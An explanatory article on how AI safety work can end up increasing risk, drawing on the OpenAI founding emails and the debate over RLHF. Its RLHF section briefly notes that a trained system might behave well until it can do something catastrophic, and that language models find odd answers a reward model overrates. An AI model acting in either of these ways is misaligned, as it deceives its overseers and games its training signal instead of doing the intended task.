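# Warning signs that an action meant to reduce AI risk may increase it

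## How an action meant to reduce AI risk can increase it

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Some people in the field argue that part of this work has increased the danger. They usually cite the founding of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer, which makes the model easier to steer and to sell. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, adds that AI safety activity contributed, in varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that now build the most powerful systems.

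A *sign reversal* occurs when an action that people expected to reduce risk increases it, compared with what would have happened without the action. "Sign" here means the plus or minus sign in arithmetic. An action that merely fails, such as a safety technique that nobody uses, is not a sign reversal because its effect is close to zero.

The comparison in that definition is the hard part. The *counterfactual effect* of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had taken it. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a good example. A first-year medical student comes across a badly injured pedestrian, announces that he knows first aid and sets to work. A passerby who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The student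 looks helpful, but his counterfactual effect may well be negative, because without him an experienced doctor would have treated the patient.

The same comparison also prevents unfair blame. The founders of a reckless AI company increased risk only if the world would have been safer without the company. It might not have been, because a rival might have hired the same researchers and done the same thing a few months later.

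Much of the argument about how an action meant to reduce AI risk can increase it concerns time. If frontier companies reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) sooner, everyone else has less time to work out how to control it. AGI means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment* defines it more loosely, as roughly a system that can do anything a human can. A *frontier company* is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

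Capability work makes AI systems able to do more, while safety work makes them less likely to do harm, whatever they are able to do. These purposes are easy to distinguish, but it is much harder to improve safety without also improving capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire for researchers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin). Researchers who fill it in have to explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and to name one way in which it could hasten those capabilities. The general capabilities it lists include reasoning, planning and efficiency, but also helpfulness and executing clear instructions, which RLHF is largely meant to improve. A researcher who means to work only on safety can therefore still help somebody build a stronger or more profitable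 system, and this unintended help is called a *capability externality*.

### Odds and stakes

An action can probably help and still be a bad idea. Suppose it has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Its expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = 7 − 9 = −2.

Over ten separate actions like this one, on average seven succeed, three backfire, and the world ends up 20 units worse off, even though a 70% success rate looks good on its own.

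With these stakes, the action breaks even when the chance of success is 75%. More generally, an action that gains G when it works and loses L when it backfires is worth taking only if the probability that it works is above L/(G + L). If the harm were 90 units, the chance of success would have to be above 90%. If the harm were 20 units, the original 70% would be enough, and the expected value would be +1. Whether the action is worth taking can therefore depend on the estimated size of the harm, which is often the number people know least about.

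The harm in the bad cases may be very large. A premise of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to improve the world, is that the best charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. On this premise, the benefits have a *heavy tail*: extreme values are rare, but common enough to make up a large share of the total. Effective altruists usually have the benefits in mind, but *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that the arguments for a heavy tail of benefits also support a heavy tail of harms.

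Their clearest new argument is that attempting a very large goal can crowd out someone more competent, who might have noticed the need and achieved the goal if you had stayed away. The chance of that may be small, but if your presence puts that person off and you then fail, the loss is as large as the benefit you hoped for.

Another of their arguments starts from how people calculate a charity's effect, by multiplying many independent quantities together. Such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution, which has a heavy tail. But a product of positive numbers is never negative, so this seems to show only that effects differ enormously in size. Something else, possibly crowding out, has to explain why some effects are negative.

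If Kokotajlo and Oprea are right, a class of projects can do net harm even when almost every project in it does good. For example, ninety-nine projects worth +1 each and one worth −200 add up to −101. They use this to argue against an earlier claim by the philosopher William MacAskill that the value of a class of interventions is roughly the value of its best member. They also conclude, more hopefully, that if some well-meant projects are catastrophic, stopping one of them is among the best things anybody can do.

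They give a reason to expect a heavy tail of harm somewhere, but no way of telling which projects are in it. In a discussion of *Counterproductive Altruism* on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, one reader gave the leading AI labs as an example, since they grew out of concern about AI safety. Someone replied that the same people might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. Both claims depend on what would have happened without those labs, which nobody has observed.

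### From accidental harm to the 2026 list

Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel published the 80,000 Hours article on 16 October 2018, according to the reading list in EA Forum's *Accidental harm*. 80,000 Hours' announcement, *New article* (2018), described it as covering six ways people unintentionally set back their own cause, and called reducing extinction risk an important but "fragile" field. 80,000 Hours has since revised the article. The six ways in the current version are making mistakes through poor judgement, damaging a field's reputation, diverting money and staff from better projects, locking in a bad direction, crowding out others, and making it harder for others to coordinate.

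The idea of a fragile field explains why the text treats some causes as riskier than others. In global health, people accept that the problem is real and can often measure success. The current version ranks AI policy and strategy as possibly the riskiest area that 80,000 Hours recommends, because outsiders dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests. When feedback is this poor, a harmful project can go on for years without anyone noticing the harm.

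In the same month, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer observed in their talk *How to avoid accidentally having a negative impact with your project* that the first person to talk about the safe development of AI may shape how everyone after them talks about it. This influence is beneficial if that person does it well and someone worse would otherwise have gone first.

Five years later, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh narrowed the question to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes four problems that could make alignment work counterproductive. The three researchers still expected that public-interest institutions could reduce these problems enough for the institutions' support of alignment to remain highly beneficial.

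Holden Karnofsky was less optimistic. He cofounded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview released in October 2025, host Rob Wiblin asked him whether somebody could be 60% confident that a well-defined AI project does more good than harm, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky said. He used alignment research as his example because it seems so benign. People might get excited about a new technique and drop another approach that would have worked. Or the technique might work fairly well and lead everyone to think the problem is closer to solved than it is.

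Karnofsky's remark was about one person's project, judged by its effects over billions of years, and not about AI safety as a whole. He said that handing out bed nets against malaria would also come out very close to 50/50 by that standard. He accepted that 60/40 was reasonable for projects with a smaller scope, and he thought that scaling up all the work at once would probably do better than 51/49, because the noise falls as the sample grows. This assumes that people make different mistakes, because an error shared by the whole field would grow with the field instead of averaging out.

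Elias Schmied opened his list of June 2026 with Karnofsky's remark. He knew of no good list of the downside risks of AI safety as a whole; *Safeguarding the Safeguards* came closest, and he found it too narrow. His own list has eight entries:

- Regulation can go wrong, for instance by concentrating power in too few hands or spreading it to people who misuse it.
- Activists can polarise people against the cause.
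- Preventing an AI takeover may make a takeover by humans more likely, and that could be worse.
- Attempts to control AI systems could create an adversarial relationship with them.
- Future AIs may themselves have interests that matter morally, which lowers the value of some safety work and raises its potential for harm.
- Weak or misleading work can give false reassurance.
- A field that grows and becomes mainstream may lose integrity and intellectual honesty.
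- Capability externalities can speed up AI progress, through technical work but also through funding, recruitment or publicity.

In a footnote, Schmied gives "maybe 60%" as his probability that AI safety has been net positive so far. He adds that he hasn't properly considered the question and that new evidence could easily change his estimate. The number is best read as one informed person's admission of doubt. It concerns the record of a whole field, whereas Karnofsky's concerns the prospects of one project. Both figures are probabilities of doing good, not expected values. As the 70% example shows, a field that is 60% likely to have helped could still be a bad bet, or a very good one, depending on the size of the harm and the benefit.

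Anthony DiGiovanni goes further than either. In *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire, he doubts that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to call a project positive or negative in expectation without an arbitrary judgement, particularly since there are effects nobody has discovered yet. This is hard to rule out, but if it is true, it applies just as much to doing nothing and gives no reason to prefer one project to another. A list of warning signs has the more modest purpose of identifying projects that could cause harm in a known way.

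### Five warning signs

A *warning sign* is a feature of an action, visible before the outcome, that somebody claims makes the action more likely to increase AI risk instead of reducing it. Five warning signs come up repeatedly, raised by writers who were mostly addressing different problems.

1. The action draws attention to how powerful AI could become, and some of the people who listen decide to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form in his typology of harms from true information, *Information Hazards* (2011); his term, which *What are information hazards* quotes, is "attention hazard".
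2. The action produces knowledge that helps people build more capable AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their questionnaire partly to catch this, and Schmied lists it under capability externalities.
3. The action does good only if its backers can control an organisation later. The nearest source is Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, which argues that the urge to "ensure" a good outcome pushes people into trying to control others, and that this will very likely backfire.
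4. The action depends on incentives that may come to reward something other than its aim. 80,000 Hours gives the case of British hospitals that faced a penalty for long waits, some of which asked ambulances to drive more slowly, and EA Forum lists a post by Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt which warns that markets in charitable impact may reward predictably harmful projects.
5. Nobody can easily undo the action. 80,000 Hours advises against hard-to-reverse steps and cites its own early publicity for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, which many people still believe is its main advice.

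Each warning sign is supported by a plausible mechanism and some examples, but not by a count of how often actions that show it turn out badly. Most of the signs also began as general advice, so applying them to AI requires a further inference.

### What counts as a warning

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. It is a particular danger here because we can't correct it by comparing the outcome with the alternatives. As 80,000 Hours says in discussing lock-in, we never see how other choices would have turned out. Ten years later, a funder who took a sensible risk and lost can look just like one who ignored an obvious danger.

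It is also nearly always possible to find someone who "knew". In a comment under *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied said that all of his entries had been known in principle several years earlier. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have identified the harmful projects in advance.

A *contemporaneous warning* therefore has to be made before the outcome is known, concern the action in question rather than technology or ambition in general, and specify the mechanism by which the action would do harm. "This will end badly" doesn't qualify, even if it turns out to be correct, because it gives no mechanism.

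Suppose a charity pays for a seat on an AI company's board, hoping to make the company more careful. Evidence that somebody foresaw trouble could come in three grades.

- *Specific and public.* A critic publishes an article that month, arguing that the seat will carry no weight once the company needs investors more than it needs the charity. Anyone can check the date and the wording, and the charity could have read it.
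- *General and public.* An essay from the same period argues that board seats rarely restrain companies that are growing fast, and doesn't mention this one. Strictly it fails the second condition. It shows that the mechanism was available to anybody who looked, but the charity would still have had to decide whether its own case was an exception.
- *Private and reported only later.* A former employee recalls, after the board has lost a fight, that she objected at the time. She may be right, and her objection may have been the most precise of the three. But memory is subject to the same hindsight as everything else, so her account needs a dated email or memo behind it before it can carry much weight.

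Even the best-documented warning shows only that somebody predicted the harm. To determine whether the harm happened, one still has to estimate what the company would have done without the charity's money. A correct warning also doesn't prove that its author had unusual foresight, because somebody objects to almost every ambitious project, and a critic who objects to all of them will be right about the ones that fail.

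## Drawing attention to powerful AI

Warning people about a dangerous technology also draws attention to its power. To persuade people that advanced AI could kill everyone, a speaker has to persuade them that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners will remember only the power. Others will accept the danger too, and decide that they or someone else responsible should build it first. Bostrom's term "attention hazard" covers both reactions.

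For a warning to increase AI risk in this way, four things have to happen in order, and any of them can fail.

1. *A speaker says that the technology would be decisive.* This has an effect only on listeners who didn't already think so. Directors who have already approved a billion dollars for AI research learn little from an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
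2. *Some listeners find the power more convincing than the danger, or think they can avoid the danger.* People who take the danger seriously will still want to build the technology if they believe that somebody is going to build it anyway and that they would be more careful.
3. *They enter the field, or pay someone they trust to get there first.* They need money or skill, and their entry has to add something. If they only hire researchers who would have done the same work elsewhere, the effect may be small.
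4. *Rivals respond.* The rivals have to notice the newcomer, take it seriously and hurry. They could also ignore it, or cooperate with it.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the fourth step mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each is tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of caution. More teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

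Four uncertain steps in a row can still be worth worrying about, because a warning usually reaches many people and only one rich listener has to respond this way. If each of 100 wealthy listeners independently has a 1% chance of founding an AI company, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same warning may also recruit safety researchers and persuade governments to act, so it may still do more good than harm even if all four steps happen.

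### Al-Zawahiri's message of 1999

A case from outside AI shows the first three steps. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its Military Committee, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these extremely dangerous weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, in his account, by warning again and again that people could easily make them from materials that were not hard to get. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna of the Combating Terrorism Center's publication, prints the message, which the journalist Alan Cullison found on a computer he bought in Kabul.

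Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had the US defence secretary, William Cohen, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Al-Qaeda started its programme in May 1999, a month after the message.

However, al-Zawahiri probably overstated the influence of American warnings. When al-Qaeda formalised its structure in the early 1990s, it included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The warnings may therefore have steered an existing interest towards biological weapons.

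The programme also failed. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist never obtained a strain of anthrax that causes disease. A report from the Belfer Center at Harvard calls the project sophisticated. That is hard to reconcile with the initial budget, although a later phase did have a laboratory in Kandahar, which al-Qaeda abandoned after the American-led intervention of October 2001. The public warnings had exaggerated how easy these weapons were to produce, which may have helped attract al-Qaeda without making it any better able to produce them.

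The comparison with AI is inexact at the second step. The danger attracted al-Qaeda because it was looking for a way to kill people, whereas OpenAI's founders said they wanted to prevent a disaster.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis and his cofounders started DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). Schmied traces DeepMind partly to AI safety activity. The evidence of such a link is much better for OpenAI, because Elon Musk later sued his OpenAI cofounder Sam Altman, and their early emails became public.

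*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), an essay by the blogger Ben Hoffman, describes how Musk became involved. The arguments of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, persuaded Musk that there was something to worry about, but he thought a colony on Mars might be a refuge. Then Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory. According to a press account that Hoffman quotes, Musk said that colonising other planets was the most important project in the world, and Hassabis replied that his own project, artificial superintelligence, was. Musk said that superintelligence was one reason to have a colony on Mars, and Hassabis told him that the AI would simply follow people there.

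The people who drew Musk's attention to powerful AI included someone who was building it. Musk might have learned how ambitious DeepMind was without reading a warning, which makes the first step less certain than Hoffman's story suggests.

Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a company that funds start-ups. On 25 May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman proposed that the mission should be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment",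 with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

Neither message explained what was wrong with Google. Musk gave his reason in court in April 2026. He said he had found that Larry Page, Google's cofounder, didn't care enough about AI safety, and that he wanted "some sort of counterpoint" to the company (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). He testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*).

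He was recalling these events as a litigant about eleven years later, and his account flatters him. But he was afraid of DeepMind at the time. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that, according to two of his cofounders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, he worried that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship".

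Warnings about AI can also lead people who accept them to build it, which doesn't quite fit the usual version of the mechanism, in which listeners ignore the danger. A comment under *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the danger, and that both met him in 2015. They seem to have accepted much of his argument. But once Altman had decided that nobody could stop AI, he treated the danger as a reason to build it. Anyone who distrusts the leading company can reason the same way, including people who distrust a company that was itself founded for this reason.

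In July 2026, Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that backing OpenAI had ended up speeding up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He pointed to Anthropic, saying its founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman. Musk owns a competing company and intends to appeal against the dismissal of his lawsuit, so he has reasons to speak badly of OpenAI, but he was also criticising his own decision.

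The emails also contain some evidence for the fourth step. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's staff the next day. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Brockman later confirmed a rise of $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that the project wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In February 2016, Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

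So a race for researchers began almost at once, though the account of DeepMind's plans comes only from a rumour that Altman passed on. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the harm comes from competitors taking less care over safety, and these messages don't show either company doing that.

### The warnings about OpenAI

Many people saw nothing to worry about. Three days after the launch, Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, asked *Fortune* readers whether they were frightened of intelligent machines dominating humankind, and wrote, "Me neither." But he mentioned a colleague's complaint that the project had plenty of technology executives and no policymakers or consumer advocates.

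On 17 December 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to OpenAI's promise to share its research, which was meant to prevent any single company from controlling powerful AI (Alexander, 2015, *Should AI Be Open?*). He thought the plan made most sense if AI improved gradually, because the main worry would then be who controlled it. But he argued that AI might instead improve abruptly, in what he and others call a "hard takeoff". A toy AI as smart as a cow on 1 January could, by 1 February, have solved one of the great open problems in mathematics and started building a ring around the sun. If safe AI is also harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps a reckless person with enough hardware to finish before anyone careful does.

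This specific, public warning came less than a week after the launch. Another came on 26 December, when the blog post *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) asked whether anyone would make nuclear technology open source in the hope that the good people with bombs would outnumber the bad ones. The post's author hadn't worried about a killer AI until OpenAI existed.

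OpenAI's founders knew of Alexander's essay. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails sent Musk a link to it and wrote that there were many good arguments that his approach "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

Sutskever answered the same morning, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message. Sutskever had summarised the argument accurately and said that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

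This addressed the danger of publishing everything, at least on paper. It did nothing about the danger of a race, and may have made that danger worse, since a rival that keeps its research secret is harder to trust. OpenAI has largely moved away from open source, as Gold and colleagues note. Alexander's warning was good for one made at the time, but OpenAI mostly stopped doing what he had warned about, so we can't tell from its later history whether he was right.

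The founders also couldn't simply have followed the advice of people worried about AI, because that advice conflicted. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by arguing for transparency and against secret, large-scale AI projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community. She wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of leaving the power to create AGI in a few hands.

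Bostrom's paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguished more finely between kinds of openness. It concluded that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives, making it less likely that a team could use any safety method and still win. O'Reilly's *Four short links* linked to the paper and quoted its main conclusions on 4 May 2016. Bostrom's concern about competition is closer to the charge people now make against OpenAI than Alexander's main objection was. But the paper is about openness in AI development in general and appeared months after the launch, so it counts as a general and public warning.

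In April 2017, Hoffman argued that OpenAI's competition with DeepMind could make AI more dangerous. He said DeepMind had previously had a comfortable lead, so it could have stopped to check its work if it came close to building something dangerous. Now that OpenAI was a credible close competitor, DeepMind had less time to check, however careful it was to begin with. Each company might also rush because it trusted itself more than the other. And because OpenAI published its results, other competitors, some of them less interested in safety, could catch up too.

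Hoffman's public warning describes a specific mechanism in detail, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of foresight. He published it sixteen months after OpenAI's launch, too late to influence the founding, in response to a grant that bought Karnofsky a seat on the company's board. He also thought the race was less likely than a second scenario, in which neither company was working on anything very relevant to superintelligence and OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, talent and attention away from the real problem.

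Hoffman added that he had talked to many people concerned about AI risk and found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. If so, their doubts were private and undated, which makes them weak evidence. A LessWrong commenter on a copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* suggested that Musk's status was too high for people to feel comfortable telling him he was wrong, but the January 2016 email shows that at least one person did tell him.

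### Was there already a race?

Several readers of Hoffman's essay disputed his description of a contest between two companies. One pointed out that any definition that included OpenAI would also have to include Facebook's AI laboratory and Google Brain, another research group at Google, and probably Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese search company. All four were older than OpenAI. Hoffman conceded that DeepMind might matter less than he had thought, and that Hassabis might just be good at self-promotion.

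The emails partly support both of them. In November 2015, Musk worried about looking hopeless and compared OpenAI's budget with those of Google and Facebook, so he knew of more than one large competitor. But he was mainly racing against one of the many laboratories, DeepMind. In February 2016, he wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was under way but thought OpenAI's contribution was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, then won all 60 of its games against other professionals. Schreiber argued that Asian governments wouldn't accept this humiliation, because Go matters far more there than chess does in the West. Someone else added that AlphaGo had been directly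 cited as a reason for new investment in AI in Korea. If that is accurate, it is better evidence than anything Hoffman offered, because it links a specific event to a decision to spend money.

This reply is a better defense of OpenAI than of the people who warned about AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo also drew attention to powerful AI, by demonstrating it. If Schmied is right that safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, then that activity is partly responsible for AlphaGo's effects.

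Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI who said he was speaking only for himself, accepted that coordination is generally harder among more groups, although he thought Hoffman greatly overstated the effect. But he thought it nearly as plausible that adding a group would improve coordination, if the group was well-intentioned enough. He asked whether Hoffman would really have left AI to Google and DeepMind and hoped for the best if he had been in Musk's place and believed they were likely to do something destructive. On this view, the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well. That fairly describes the founders' bet, but it means the case for OpenAI depended on the company keeping its good intentions under pressure and on its rivals trusting those intentions.

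Other commenters pointed to a benefit Hoffman had neglected. Jeffrey Ladish argued that safety researchers become more credible when their organisation makes real progress in machine learning, and that safety organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky cofounded, couldn't gain the same credibility. Hoffman doubted that the added credibility would lead to much more safety research.

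The companies' own records could help settle the matter. OpenAI launched in December 2015, and AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. If DeepMind's records show that it increased its budget, shortened its safety checks or brought forward its plans between those dates, and gave OpenAI as the reason, Hoffman's account becomes much more likely. If the changes came after the match, or the records hardly mention OpenAI, his critics were probably right. Government papers could also help, because officials often have to say why they are asking for money.

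The job offers that OpenAI's recruits received elsewhere are evidence about the third step. In February 2016 Brockman listed these offers, which included $250,000 a year from DeepMind to one recruit and a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's laboratory to another. These people weren't going to leave the field. Hoffman himself wrote in the comments that without OpenAI its researchers would presumably be doing AI research somewhere else. If OpenAI did speed up AI in those years, it probably did so mainly through what its researchers achieved together or by putting pressure on competitors.

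It is harder to say how much the original warnings contributed. That depends on whether Musk and Altman would have backed an AI laboratory without encountering Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments. Altman's first email to Musk begins with the question of whether anyone could stop AI, so danger was clearly part of his thinking. But Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on AI, and Hassabis was telling people like Musk that superintelligence was the most important project in the world. The warnings probably helped create OpenAI, but it is much less certain that they brought AGI closer, because so many other people were already trying to build it.

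## Human-feedback training and the speed of AI progress

The usual example of a capability externality, where safety research also advances AI capabilities, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop it, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it helpful. If you ask it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Companies usually start correcting this with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate good answers. RLHF then adds three steps.

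1. *People compare outputs.* The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. *A reward model learns their preferences.* This second model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
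3. *The language model trains against the reward model.* It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, because otherwise it tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

This appealed to safety researchers because nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system, but people can often recognise a good result. Paul Christiano, who had defended OpenAI in the argument over Hoffman's essay, worked on RLHF there from 2017 to 2020. He gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, since people can't always judge the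 consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it had the chance to do something catastrophic. He wanted RLHF to work so that researchers would start on those problems.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) showed that a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

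Applying RLHF to language models took longer. Christiano recalls that a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project the next year, and Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. The team then refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members of this safety team, rather than outsiders using its published research, began applying the method to OpenAI's products.

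OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company has an obvious reason to want a smaller model that gives better-liked answers. But the smaller model had also learned from answers written by people, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on people's comparisons of answers.

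OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano mainly argued that basic solutions have to come first. It is hard to interest people in a problem that RLHF can't solve if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. Researchers also learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. Several more ambitious proposals need the same parts as RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Christiano added that safety researchers who avoided everything useful would have little engineering experience when they needed it.

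He conceded in the comments that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working with a small version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked meanwhile on methods better suited to small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. It weakens his case considerably, because the main benefit of having RLHF early was supposed to be an early start on the methods that came next.

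His second argument was that others would have developed the method anyway. In early 2023 he thought that RLHF added little to companies' revenue, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but he thought this would also make it more likely that somebody would build it. He also thought that safety researchers couldn't account for much of AI's progress, because there were few of them and they had little interest in speeding it up.

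Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would only have postponed a more abrupt advance. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then spent heavily once they noticed their mistake. The gap between what systems could do and what people have so far got them to do is called an *overhang*. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so he preferred gradual progress toward such systems to a late rush. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, objected that getting more out of existing systems is itself a way of discovering new capabilities, so removing an overhang also speeds up progress.

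Some critics feared that RLHF would hide a model's faults without fixing them. Christiano answered that without RLHF people would find other superficial fixes, and that researchers could still train models without it in order to study them. He thought each RLHF project needed an argument that it dealt with an important failure, and didn't claim that all such work was good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a survey of the method, is less favourable. It describes a "capabilities capture", in which RLHF's contribution to capabilities has become more prominent than its contribution to safety.

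In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, the small accelerations would quickly add up. A hundred people who each brought powerful AI three days closer would together bring it about ten months closer.

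### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's essay appeared, was "very confused" that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He thought that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had removed a commercial bottleneck, because earlier chatbots were hard to control and produced text that embarrassed their makers. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

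Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public did not know how good language models had become. He also thought that a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

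Comparing two of OpenAI's models gives a rough test of the effect of RLHF. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated outputs, and used RLHF on text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. One commenter who worked with these models most days saw a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but was much less sure of any improvement after that. Another, who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue. OpenAI may also have trained the two davinci models on different data, so even a careful comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

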